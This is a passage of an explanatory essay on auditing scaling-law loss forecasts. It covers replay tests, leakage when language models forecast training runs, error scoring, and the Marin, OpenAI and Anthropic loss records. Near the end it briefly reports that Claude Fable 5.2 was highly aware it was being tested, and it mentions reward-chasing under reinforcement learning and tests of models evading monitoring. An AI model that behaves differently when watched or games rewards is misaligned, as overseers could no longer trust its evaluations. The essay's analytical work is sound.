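| Cutoff (FLOPs) | Rungs in the fit | Scale forecast | Forecast | Measured | Error |
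|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 2 | 10^20 | 2.53 | 2.62 | −3.3% |
| 10^19 | 2 | 10^21 | 2.23 | 2.30 | −2.9% |
| 10^20 | 3 | 10^21 | 2.31 | 2.30 | +0.5% |

Only the second row forecasts across a 100-fold increase in compute, which is as far as the target forecast must reach. It relies on a fit to two noisy rungs, so 2.9% probably overstates the error of a forecast fitted to four. The first two errors come from the same fit, so together they count as little more than one piece of evidence.

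The table leaves out the card's rule for dropping curves. With a cutoff of 10^20 FLOPs, even the best candidate misses the top rung by 2.9%, so the rule drops every candidate, and the card doesn't specify what to do then. A rolling replay on an older ladder, before the laboratory sealed its rules, might have revealed this gap. A laboratory that finds the gap later can fix the rule in its next card, but if it changes the rule for this forecast, it can no longer describe the procedure as frozen.

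The recipe also limits how low the cutoff can go. The card's learning rate formula was fit to runs below 10^19 FLOPs, so a replay with a cutoff of 10^18 would train its small runs with settings based partly on larger runs. To use that cutoff, the auditor would have to refit the formula and retrain the runs.

### An independent rerun of *Prescriptive Scaling*

*Prescriptive Scaling of LM Capabilities* reports a rerun of the study in which Zhang and colleagues estimated the best benchmark score available at each amount of pretraining compute. The rerun applied both the original code and a new program, written from the study's equations, to the released score tables. Before any result was interpreted, the new program had to match the six published scores for 10^24 FLOPs. The largest difference was 0.0005. According to the report's *Executive summary*, all six claims it checked held up.

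For anyone writing a forecast card, the rerun's most useful result is its check of the method's three settings: the quantile (0.98), a smoothing constant (50) and a penalty on steep curves (0.001). When the rerun changed them one at a time, every alternative moved at least one of the six scores by 0.0065 or more, so the stated values are very probably the ones behind the published numbers. But *Capability boundaries are estimated via smoothed pinball-loss quantile regression*, the rerun's page on settings, also documents a mismatch between the paper and the code. The paper adds the penalty to the sum of the errors over all 3,663 models, while the code adds it to their mean, which makes the penalty 3,663 times as strong as the equation implies. Following the equation literally would amount to almost no penalty, and removing the penalty moved one score by 0.025, so the stored code was needed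 to resolve the ambiguity.

The rerun also repeated the study's rolling test, which fits a curve to the models of one period and checks it on those of the next. The curve should lie above 98% of models. *Unlike the stable boundaries for BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro, and MUSR* reports each comparison separately. On the hardest MATH problems, the share of later models below the curve fell short of 98% by 5.0, 1.2 and 3.1 points. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the share fell short by 6.7 and 0.8 points, then exceeded the target by 1.9. The claim that the IFEval curve drifts therefore depends mostly on the first comparison.

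When the rerun assigned models to periods at random as a control, the gap between the two drifting benchmarks and the four stable ones shrank from 3.9 points to 0.9, which suggests that most of the pattern comes from time. Another control added an artificial shift of 0.8 to the scores in the test for contaminated benchmark questions. The estimated shift rose from 0.58 to 1.38 and the p-value fell from 0.15 to 0.0005, so the test can detect a shift of that size.

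The rerun is good evidence that the published numbers follow from the published data. It didn't retest any language model, and it used tables released after the last period, not snapshots from each cutoff. It also couldn't remove hindsight from the choice of curve. Zhang and colleagues compared four kinds of curve on the later periods and adopted the S-shaped one, which had the lowest error there. The runner-up's error was 2.4 points, compared with 2.2, so hindsight probably improved the reported error only slightly.

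### Language models as forecasters

A language model can also make the forecast, given the ladder or the start of a run. This makes replay harder, because the outcome may be in the model's training data, where an auditor can't remove it or replace it with random numbers.

Zhao and colleagues tested how well 11 language models predict the course of training runs. They collected 682 real public runs: 150 each of pretraining, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) and reinforcement learning, and 232 that individuals and groups had uploaded to Hugging Face. Each forecaster saw the first 20% of a run's loss or reward curve and predicted eight later points. The language models also received the run's settings, a description and code excerpts. The eight baselines included simple curve fits, general time-series forecasting models, and predictors trained on past runs. Forecasting from a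 run's own early checkpoints, as here, is easier than forecasting from a ladder.

They scored each run by the ratio ρ of the forecast's average error to the error of repeating the last observed value. The skill score is

S = 1 − exp(average of ln ρ)

Repeating the last value gives S = 0, and a perfect forecast gives S = 1. If the ratios on two runs are 0.25 and 1.5, their geometric mean is 0.61 and S is 1 − 0.61 = 0.39. The table compares the best language model with the strongest curve fitter in the main comparison, LC-PFN, which is a neural network trained on artificial learning curves.

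| Test set | Best language model | LC-PFN |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Community runs | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| 129 later runs | 0.74 | 0.64 |

On pretraining, the difference is within the margin of error. The language models' advantage is clearest on noisy reward curves, where the settings and code help. No method reliably spotted failing runs in advance. Just before a failure, the best language models ranked a failing run above a healthy one about 73% of the time.

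The forecasting models could also use information that the early curve didn't contain. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models in which a change to the code took effect only after the 20% mark. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 picked the better run in all 36 pairs. But the change always made the loss worse, so always predicting that it would hurt would have worked equally well. In a second set of 72 runs, some changes helped and others hurt, and the two models got 36 and 35 of 36 pairs right. Without the descriptions, both performed at chance.

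### Controlling for what the forecaster has seen

Zhao and colleagues froze the three main test sets with hashes before running any model on them. They kept runs that continue or branch off one another on the same side of the split between training and test data, because such runs share part of their history. They also removed from the training data every run from the same sweep as a test run, meaning runs that differed only in settings such as the learning rate. NCPL, a predictor trained on past runs, scored 0.79 when its training data included other runs from the test run's sweep and 0.28 when it did not. Part of the drop was chance, because training the same predictor again on nearly the same data gave quite different scores. Averaging two versions for the affected sources gave 0.37, still less than half of the original score.

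The 129 later runs test whether the language models relied on memory. All of them began after 26 September 2026, when the test sets and prompts were already fixed, so the models can't have trained on the results. LC-PFN has no memory of any real run, so if the language models beat it by remembering outcomes, their lead should have shrunk on the later runs. Instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead grew from 0.04 on the original pretraining and fine-tuning runs to 0.09 on the later ones. The later runs were mostly smooth pretraining losses, and about half came from two university course projects, so they don't show that the models' lead on rewards also doesn't come from memory.

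The usual check for memorized answers compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so no model could have memorized an answer. Four still did noticeably better on the older of these questions, which the check would count as a leak. Models legitimately know more about events close to their cutoff, and scores alone can't separate that knowledge from memorized answers.

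Zhang and Stadie measured the effect of a deliberate leak by continuing to train two copies of the same model on the same 95 million tokens, including invented news documents about 988 forecasting questions. One copy's documents stated the outcomes, and the other's had them removed. They randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. On questions with no documents, the two copies scored about the same. The copy that had seen the outcomes did better by about 0.01 after one document, 0.04 after 16 and 0.063 after 64.

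A short calculation shows why partial memory matters so much. If the model moves its honest forecast P a fraction w of the way towards the outcome Y, the remaining error is (1 − w)(P − Y). The squared error is then (1 − w)² times the honest one, a saving of

w(2 − w) × (P − Y)²

If recall moves a forecast halfway to the true answer, it removes 75% of the squared error, and moving it 30% of the way removes 51%. For example, a leak-free loss forecast of 2.033 would become 1.995 if recall moved it halfway to the true loss of 1.956. The result would look like a good but imperfect forecast, with no obvious sign of a leak.

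Memory improves a forecast most when the forecast would have been furthest off without it. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula overstated the gain on the hardest questions, where the model used less of what it had read. This suggests that in scaling forecasts, memory would help most on the surprising runs, which make the best tests.

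An auditor can check that the scrambled-future test detects leaks by running it on a script with a known leak. To make one, the auditor copies the fitting script and adds a line that reads the target's loss.

Web search gives a model another way to learn the outcome. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) tested three models on questions that resolved after their training cutoffs and let them search only for older pages. The researchers split each model's reasoning into claims and estimated how much each one influenced the prediction. Claims containing later information accounted for 17% to 19% of the influence with search and less than 1% without it. Later information can get through because websites update old pages and search engines often misdate them. A frozen copy of the web, like FutureSearch's, removes most of this problem.

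### When the question gives away the answer

A forecaster with no memory of the outcome and no access to later data can still infer something about the answer from the fact that the question was asked. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveler from 2035 who asks whether anyone will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because otherwise the traveler couldn't know it yet. In their more realistic example, someone in 2021 asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. A forecaster who meets that question in a 2025 test of resolved questions can infer that she didn't, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published forecasting set leaked their answers this way, and at least 10% in another.

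The same thing can happen with training runs. Suppose the target run is due to finish on 31 October, and on 10 October the laboratory tests a language model on questions that already have answers. One of them is whether the loss will fall below 2.0 before the run ends. The answer can't be "no" until the run ends, so the model can answer "yes" without knowing anything about scaling. Asking for a final loss also reveals that the run finished. Zhao and colleagues scored only runs that finished, so their forecasters could safely ignore the chance that a run would diverge, which a forecaster working before the run starts can't do.

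Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could already be known at the time of the test. For training runs, this means waiting until every run's planned end date has passed and including runs that diverged or stopped early. An auditor can ask about the runs on the public, numbered list of forecast cards, because the laboratory added each one before anyone knew how it would end.

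## Scoring the outcome, and the record of forecasts made in advance

When the target run finishes, the laboratory compares its loss with the forecast on the card, usually by calculating the percentage error on the total loss. Nearly every published forecast looks excellent by that score, including Marin's forecast for its largest Delphi run, which was off by no more than 0.2%. In the running example, a 0.2% error would mean a forecast of 1.952 for a run that finishes at 1.956.

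### What a 0.2% miss is worth

Percentage errors on total loss look small because most of the loss is floor. The floor of 1.6 is 82% of the target's loss, so a forecast that the target will reach the floor is only 18% too low. A forecast that the target will do no better than the top rung, despite using a hundred times the compute, is 18% too high. An error of 3% may seem small, but it is a sixth of the error from assuming no improvement.

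Dividing by the excess loss takes the floor out. The miss of 0.004 is 1.1% of the target's excess loss of 0.356. For a laboratory deciding what to buy, compute is a more useful unit still. To finish at the forecast loss L_f instead of the measured loss L, the target would have needed its compute multiplied by

((L − L∞)/(L_f − L∞))^(1/α)

With α at 0.15, the power is 6.7, so a small percentage error in the excess loss becomes one nearly seven times as large in compute. Here the factor is 1.078, so reaching the forecast loss would have taken about 8% more compute, or roughly $20,000 more on a run costing $250,000.

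The table scores four forecasts against an outcome of 1.956. The last three are the forecast and the two baselines on the laboratory's card.

| Forecast | Value | Error in total loss | Error in excess loss | Compute needed to reach the forecast loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A miss the size of Delphi's | 1.952 | −0.2% | −1.1% | 108% of the target's |
| The card | 1.95 | −0.3% | −1.7% | 112% |
| Single power law with an estimated floor | 2.01 | +2.8% | +15% | 39% |
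| No improvement on the top rung | 2.30 | +17.6% | +97% | 1.1% |

The card's forecast error is 57 times smaller than the weakest baseline's and 9 times smaller than the single power law's. The second comparison is more informative, because a competent forecaster would have used the single power law anyway.

The last two columns require a floor. If the true floor were 1.4, with its corresponding exponent of 0.129, the miss of 0.004 would be equivalent to 6% of the compute. With a floor of 1.8, it would be equivalent to 16%. A forecaster who picks the scoring floor after the run can pick a flattering one, so the card should specify the floor or commit the forecaster to reporting the whole range. The percentage error on total loss needs no floor, so it is worth keeping beside the others.

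Variation between seeds limits how accurate any forecast of a single run can be expected to look. The card assumes that a run's loss varies with the seed by about 0.027, or 1.4%. Even a forecast equal to the exact average over all possible seeds would miss a single run by about 0.022, and would land within 0.004 (0.2%) of it only 12% of the time, so a hit that close would be mostly luck. Large real runs may well vary less, but one run can't show whether they do. The practical solution is to train several seeds at a smaller scale, measure the spread, and report the miss as a multiple of it.

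An interval needs its own score, because a wide enough interval always contains the outcome. A standard score for 90% intervals is the interval's width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Lower scores are better. The card's interval, from 1.88 to 2.02, contains the outcome and scores 0.14. An interval from 1.60 to 2.31 also contains it but scores 0.71. An overconfident interval from 1.90 to 1.92 misses the outcome by 0.036 and scores 0.74.

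### How much one hit proves

Suppose three forecasting methods have normally distributed errors with standard deviations of 0.5%, 1% and 3%. Their forecasts land within 0.2% of the outcome 31%, 16% and 5% of the time. One forecast that close therefore favors the best method over the worst by about six to one, but over the middle one by only two to one. If someone using the worst method sealed ten independent forecasts and revealed only the closest, the chance of it landing within 0.2% would be 42%, higher than the 31% for a single forecast from the best method.

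Intervals take even longer to check. If 90% intervals contain the outcome only 60% of the time, three in a row will still contain it 22% of the time. Detecting the problem reliably would take about ten outcomes. The usual intervals are suspect because, according to *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, they rely on assumptions that extrapolation violates, such as a correct formula and normally distributed errors.

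Several correct forecasts also count for less when the forecasters have read one another's predictions. In a 2022 tournament, domain experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted MATH and MMLU scores in roughly July and again in October. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, a retrospective by someone who published his own forecasts between those dates, at least some participants cited his in the second round.

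### GPT-4

OpenAI made the best-known early forecast of a large run. It predicted the final loss of GPT-4, released in March 2023, on text from its own codebase, using models trained with about a ten-thousandth of the compute. In the company's technical report, GPT-4's loss falls on the curve fitted to the smaller models. OpenAI also registered a prediction for GPT-4's HumanEval score before training ended.

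This forecast is hard to score by the standards above because OpenAI withheld the model's size and compute, and published a plot instead of figures for the forecast and its error. OpenAI also registered the forecast internally, so we have only the company's word for the dates. The same report also shows a trend that would have misled a forecaster. Accuracy on a test of hindsight bias fell as earlier models got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the decline.

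### Delphi

Marin's Delphi forecast, from May 2026, is the best documented case. Marin fixed a recipe that turns a compute budget into a complete model configuration. It trained a grid of models at budgets from 3×10^18 to 3×10^20 FLOPs, dividing each budget between parameters and tokens in several ways, and fitted a scaling law to them. It then registered a forecast of the final loss for a model with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens, at about 10^23 FLOPs. All the models used the same architecture and the same mixture of web text, code and mathematics. The actual loss came within 0.2% of the forecast.

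The forecast is impressive mainly because it extrapolated so far. The target used about 300 times the compute of the largest runs in the fit, or 2.5 factors of ten, compared with two in the running example. If Delphi's floor and exponent resemble the invented ones in that example, a 0.2% miss corresponds to about 8% of the compute.

The recipe also had to extrapolate, because its learning rate formula has a reference length of 2.5 billion tokens and the target was 240 times as long. A poor formula would have raised the loss above the forecast, so the accurate forecast is evidence for the formula as well as for the curve.

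Information could still have leaked from the models Marin trained at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOPs, between the fitted runs and the target. Marin classes these runs as held out, so their losses did not enter the fit. But its model card does not date them, so it is unclear whether the team had seen their results when it settled the recipe or registered the forecast.

In the running example, floors of 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8 all fit the ladder, and they predict 2.066, 2.102 and 2.150 for a run at 10^22 FLOPs. A laboratory that had trained that run and got 2.102 would know that the outer two predictions were about 2% off, and could choose 1.6 without putting the run in the fit. Its forecast would then reach only ten times past what it had seen, not a hundred.

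Two things count in Marin's favor. The reference length suggests that the team calibrated the recipe on small runs, although the team could still have adjusted the exponent later. Marin's GitHub issues are also public, so an auditor could check whether the intermediate runs finished before the registration. Until someone does, the forecast counts as clean. If the runs did finish first, the forecast would still be prospective, but over a factor of ten.

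A separate project has since used the Delphi models to study continued training on more specialized data. In *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a reader can lower the largest budget in the fit to 2×10^20 FLOPs and see the predictions for 10^21 and 10^22 get worse. This rolling replay shows how much a long extrapolation depends on the largest budget included.

Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, describes the Delphi laws as able to predict models 300 times larger within 0.2%, but the evidence for this general claim about the method is one target. A method with a typical error of 1% would come within 0.2% about one time in six.

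### When a run beats its forecast

Marin's second registered forecast concerned a mixture-of-experts model that used only 16 billion of its 129 billion parameters for each token. The training budget was 10^23 FLOPs, and Marin registered a predicted loss of 2.252 before launch. The run had finished by 24 May 2026, about a month later, with a lower loss than forecast, according to Backlist's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026), which reproduces a post by the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang. Hall puts the result within 1% of the prediction, so the final loss was between about 2.23 and 2.25.

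A run that finishes 1% below its predicted loss is as badly predicted as one that finishes 1% above, even though the lower loss is better for the model. People rarely treat the two errors alike, because a loss below the forecast feels like a success. This gives a laboratory a reason to register a cautious number. In the running example, a laboratory that expects a loss of 1.95 could register 2.00 and later announce that its model had beaten the prediction. A symmetric score, reported alongside a baseline, corrects for this.

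Nothing suggests that Marin padded its forecast. A miss of less than 1% would leave little room for padding, but it isn't trivial. With the invented floor and exponent, reaching a loss 1% below 2.252 on the forecast curve would take 26% more compute. The same conversion from loss to compute affects efficiency claims. Hall reports that the new recipe was 6.7 times as efficient as the dense Delphi recipe in theory, and 3.6 times on the chips Marin used. If the larger figure comes from reading compute off a loss curve, a 1% error in the loss would change it by about a quarter.

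The next test is a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, which Marin began training on 18 trillion tokens in August 2026. By the usual formula, the run takes about 2.5×10^24 FLOPs, 25 times as much as either earlier target. On 2 September, about two weeks into the run, Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public prediction for the finished model's score on Paloma, a standard collection of test texts. Whether the prediction was made in advance depends on the date of the GitHub comment containing the number, because a forecast posted after the start could have drawn on the run's early losses. On 3 September, Hall wrote that the run was matching the predictions so far.

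Pretraining ended on 5 November, almost four weeks ahead of schedule. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) marks five changes on the loss curve. One changed how data moves between the experts, two altered the mixture of training data, and two lengthened the passages the model reads, from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then to 65,000. The change in data movement should not affect the loss much. The others could, since a model usually predicts better when it sees more of the preceding text, and its score on a fixed set of texts depends on what it has read. The forecast covers these changes only if Marin had scheduled them before making it. If the team chose any of them in response to the loss, comparing the final score with the predicted one is no longer a fair test of the forecast.

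### Forecasting other people's models

Marin forecasts runs that it controls. Outsiders have to forecast models whose recipes they don't know, and here the record is rougher.

In February 2025 a group of forecasters extrapolated AI models' Elo ratings, which are based on head-to-head comparisons, from their release dates, and then used those ratings to predict success on tests of AI agents. They had checked the method on 38 existing models. They predicted that by the beginning of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix real problems in open-source software.

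The best published scores at that point were a little over 80%, so the forecast was about 6 points too high. It clearly beat the naive assumption of no progress, which would have missed by about 16 points because the best score when the forecast appeared was around 65%. It looks less good in terms of failures, because it predicted a failure rate of 13% and the best agents' rate was still nearly 20%. By April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview had passed 87%, so the forecast was early by about four months at most. The forecast was too high even though the forecasters had warned that it might be too conservative, since their method ignored gains from letting models reason for longer.

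They also predicted 54% for general-purpose agents whose developers had put little effort into drawing out the model's abilities. This prediction is harder to score, because someone has to decide after the fact which agents count. The two predictions are 33 points apart, and a generous judge could match a wide range of results to one or the other.

In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto registered predictions for models that did not yet exist, using scaling laws fitted to about 100 public models from many developers. To score forecasts like theirs, an outsider has to wait for the new models, estimate the compute used to train each one, and run the same version of each benchmark under the same conditions. A model's developer, by contrast, gets its final loss from the training run without extra work.

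### The loss histories of OpenAI and Anthropic

Frontier laboratories used to keep their pretraining losses secret. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, published the company's log-perplexity (another name for the loss) from GPT-3.5 onwards, measured on a held-out sample of its own code. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, responded with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

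The table gives some of the values, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
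| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased November model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Readers can't compare Anthropic's and OpenAI's test losses, because each company uses its own test text. The index scores aren't quite comparable either, since Anthropic tested its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's at public ones.

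For METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss falls by 0.022 a year for three years, until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The fit describes the data carefully, but it is a reconstruction rather than a forecast, because the position of the break came from losses that already existed. Extending the slow line at the start of 2026 would have predicted a fall of about 0.02 by November, but the actual fall was more than 0.1.

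The horizontal axis of these curves is calendar time, so they aren't scaling laws in the sense used so far. A scaling law also needs a single recipe, and every point here comes from a different one. Compute doesn't explain the trend. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOPs, many of them far less, and Kaplan attributes the growth in capability mainly to better algorithms. A forecaster can extend such a trend only by assuming that researchers will keep finding improvements at the same rate.

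Anthropic's figures show how much freedom such an extension leaves the forecaster. The best released Claude model went from 0.250 in April 2026 to 0.237 in November, and continuing that line for six months gives 0.226. The unreleased models went from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November, and continuing that line gives 0.199. The forecasts differ by 13%, though both use real numbers from one company. The first line tracks the best model on sale and the second tracks the best model Anthropic has internally, which are slightly different things, so a forecaster who hadn't specified which one they meant could claim either result.

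The measurements are also open to question. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi relays a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer packs 5% more text into each token, the loss per token rises by about 5% even if the model predicts equally well. This could hide some real progress in those years. thezvi also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact. thezvi doubts this, though the test set is small.

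Microsoft has since scored its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, so the two companies' numbers are directly comparable. For other comparisons, Microsoft suggests measuring loss per byte of text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

A forecast for the next model would be a proper test. OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November. If the steep line continues, the loss should reach 0.70 after about eleven weeks and 0.68 after four months. OpenAI could seal a forecast like this, with the test set, the tokenizer and the date, before the run starts. Pachocki's forecast is looser. He expects further "transformative capabilities" as the loss enters the range from 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't say when that will be and adds that he doesn't know what the capabilities will be, so no outcome could clearly contradict him.

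### Using the loss as a limit

Beyond forecasting, Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, set partly in terms of the loss, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He argues that this one number has described an extraordinary range of abilities and has kept its meaning since the early GPT models, while benchmarks saturate within a few years. He also argues that surprising new abilities come mostly from progress in pretraining, so a falling loss is a warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

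His examples are GPT-3.5, which conversed fluently at a loss of about 0.99; GPT-4, which could reason in steps at 0.91; and a recent model that began to produce major mathematical results at about 0.76. He concedes that nobody could have said beforehand which ability would arrive at which loss. Forecasters may therefore be able to predict the loss in advance but still match abilities to it only afterwards. He also lists the unknown floor of the loss among the problems. As the loss nears that floor, progress will appear to slow, although each small gain may bring a larger leap in ability.

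Kaplan agrees that the loss is an excellent research tool and useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit, and his strongest evidence is in the table. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index because of later reinforcement learning, which trains a model on tasks with rewards. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but is much weaker, so a limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. A good forecast of the loss therefore covers only the first stage of building a modern model.

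His objection about gaming applies to scoring, because a developer under a limit has a reason to make its loss look worse. It would lose almost nothing by doing so, since customers don't buy a base model for its loss. As 机器之心 recounts the argument, a developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text diverge from the text the model was trained on. None of these changes would weaken the model that customers eventually use. Faking a low capability score is harder, since the developer would have to ship a worse product or lie to auditors.

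In the running example, a lower limit of 1.95 would allow a target run that finishes at 1.956. If the run were heading for 1.94, stopping it while the learning rate was still a little high could keep the loss above the limit. Stopping early can also make a forecast look accurate when the loss would otherwise fall below it. This is a good reason to fix the end of the schedule on the card and to have an outsider measure the loss.

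Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers to use more reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic's automated audits gave lower misalignment scores to its models with larger bases, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested. He would keep the loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and outside evaluators working inside the companies.

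### The forecasts nobody publishes

The published errors of prospective forecasts are small. The error was at most 0.2% for Delphi, at most 0.49% for the four ArchSpace runs, at most 0.66% for the five particle-physics models of *Predict before you train*, and less than 1% for the mixture-of-experts run. Choshen and colleagues forecast the largest models in families that other people had trained, and reported a best typical error of 4%.

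Part of the difference is surely real. The teams that forecast in advance built their ladders for the purpose, with one recipe and careful tuning, and most of them extrapolated less far than Delphi. But selective publication would produce the same pattern. Suppose twenty teams make forecasts whose errors have a standard deviation of 3%, and each publishes only if its error is within 1%. About five of them will publish, with an average absolute error of 0.5%, compared with 2.4% for all twenty.

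This can happen without dishonesty. When a forecast misses, there is often an explanation, such as a loss spike or a change of data, and the team may reasonably decide that the forecast no longer tests anything. Failed runs produce no final loss to score. Companies also make many forecasts they never intended to publish. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), for instance, describes a framework that uses scaling to make pretraining decisions, and such a framework constantly generates predictions. A company has little reason to release the failed ones, and may have commercial reasons to keep the successful ones private too.

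Readers can check whether a forecast was published before its result was known. Marin announced its prediction for the 535-billion-parameter model during the training run, so people would notice if it dropped the forecast. OpenAI published its GPT-4 forecast only with the finished model, so it could have left the plot out of its report if the forecast had missed badly.
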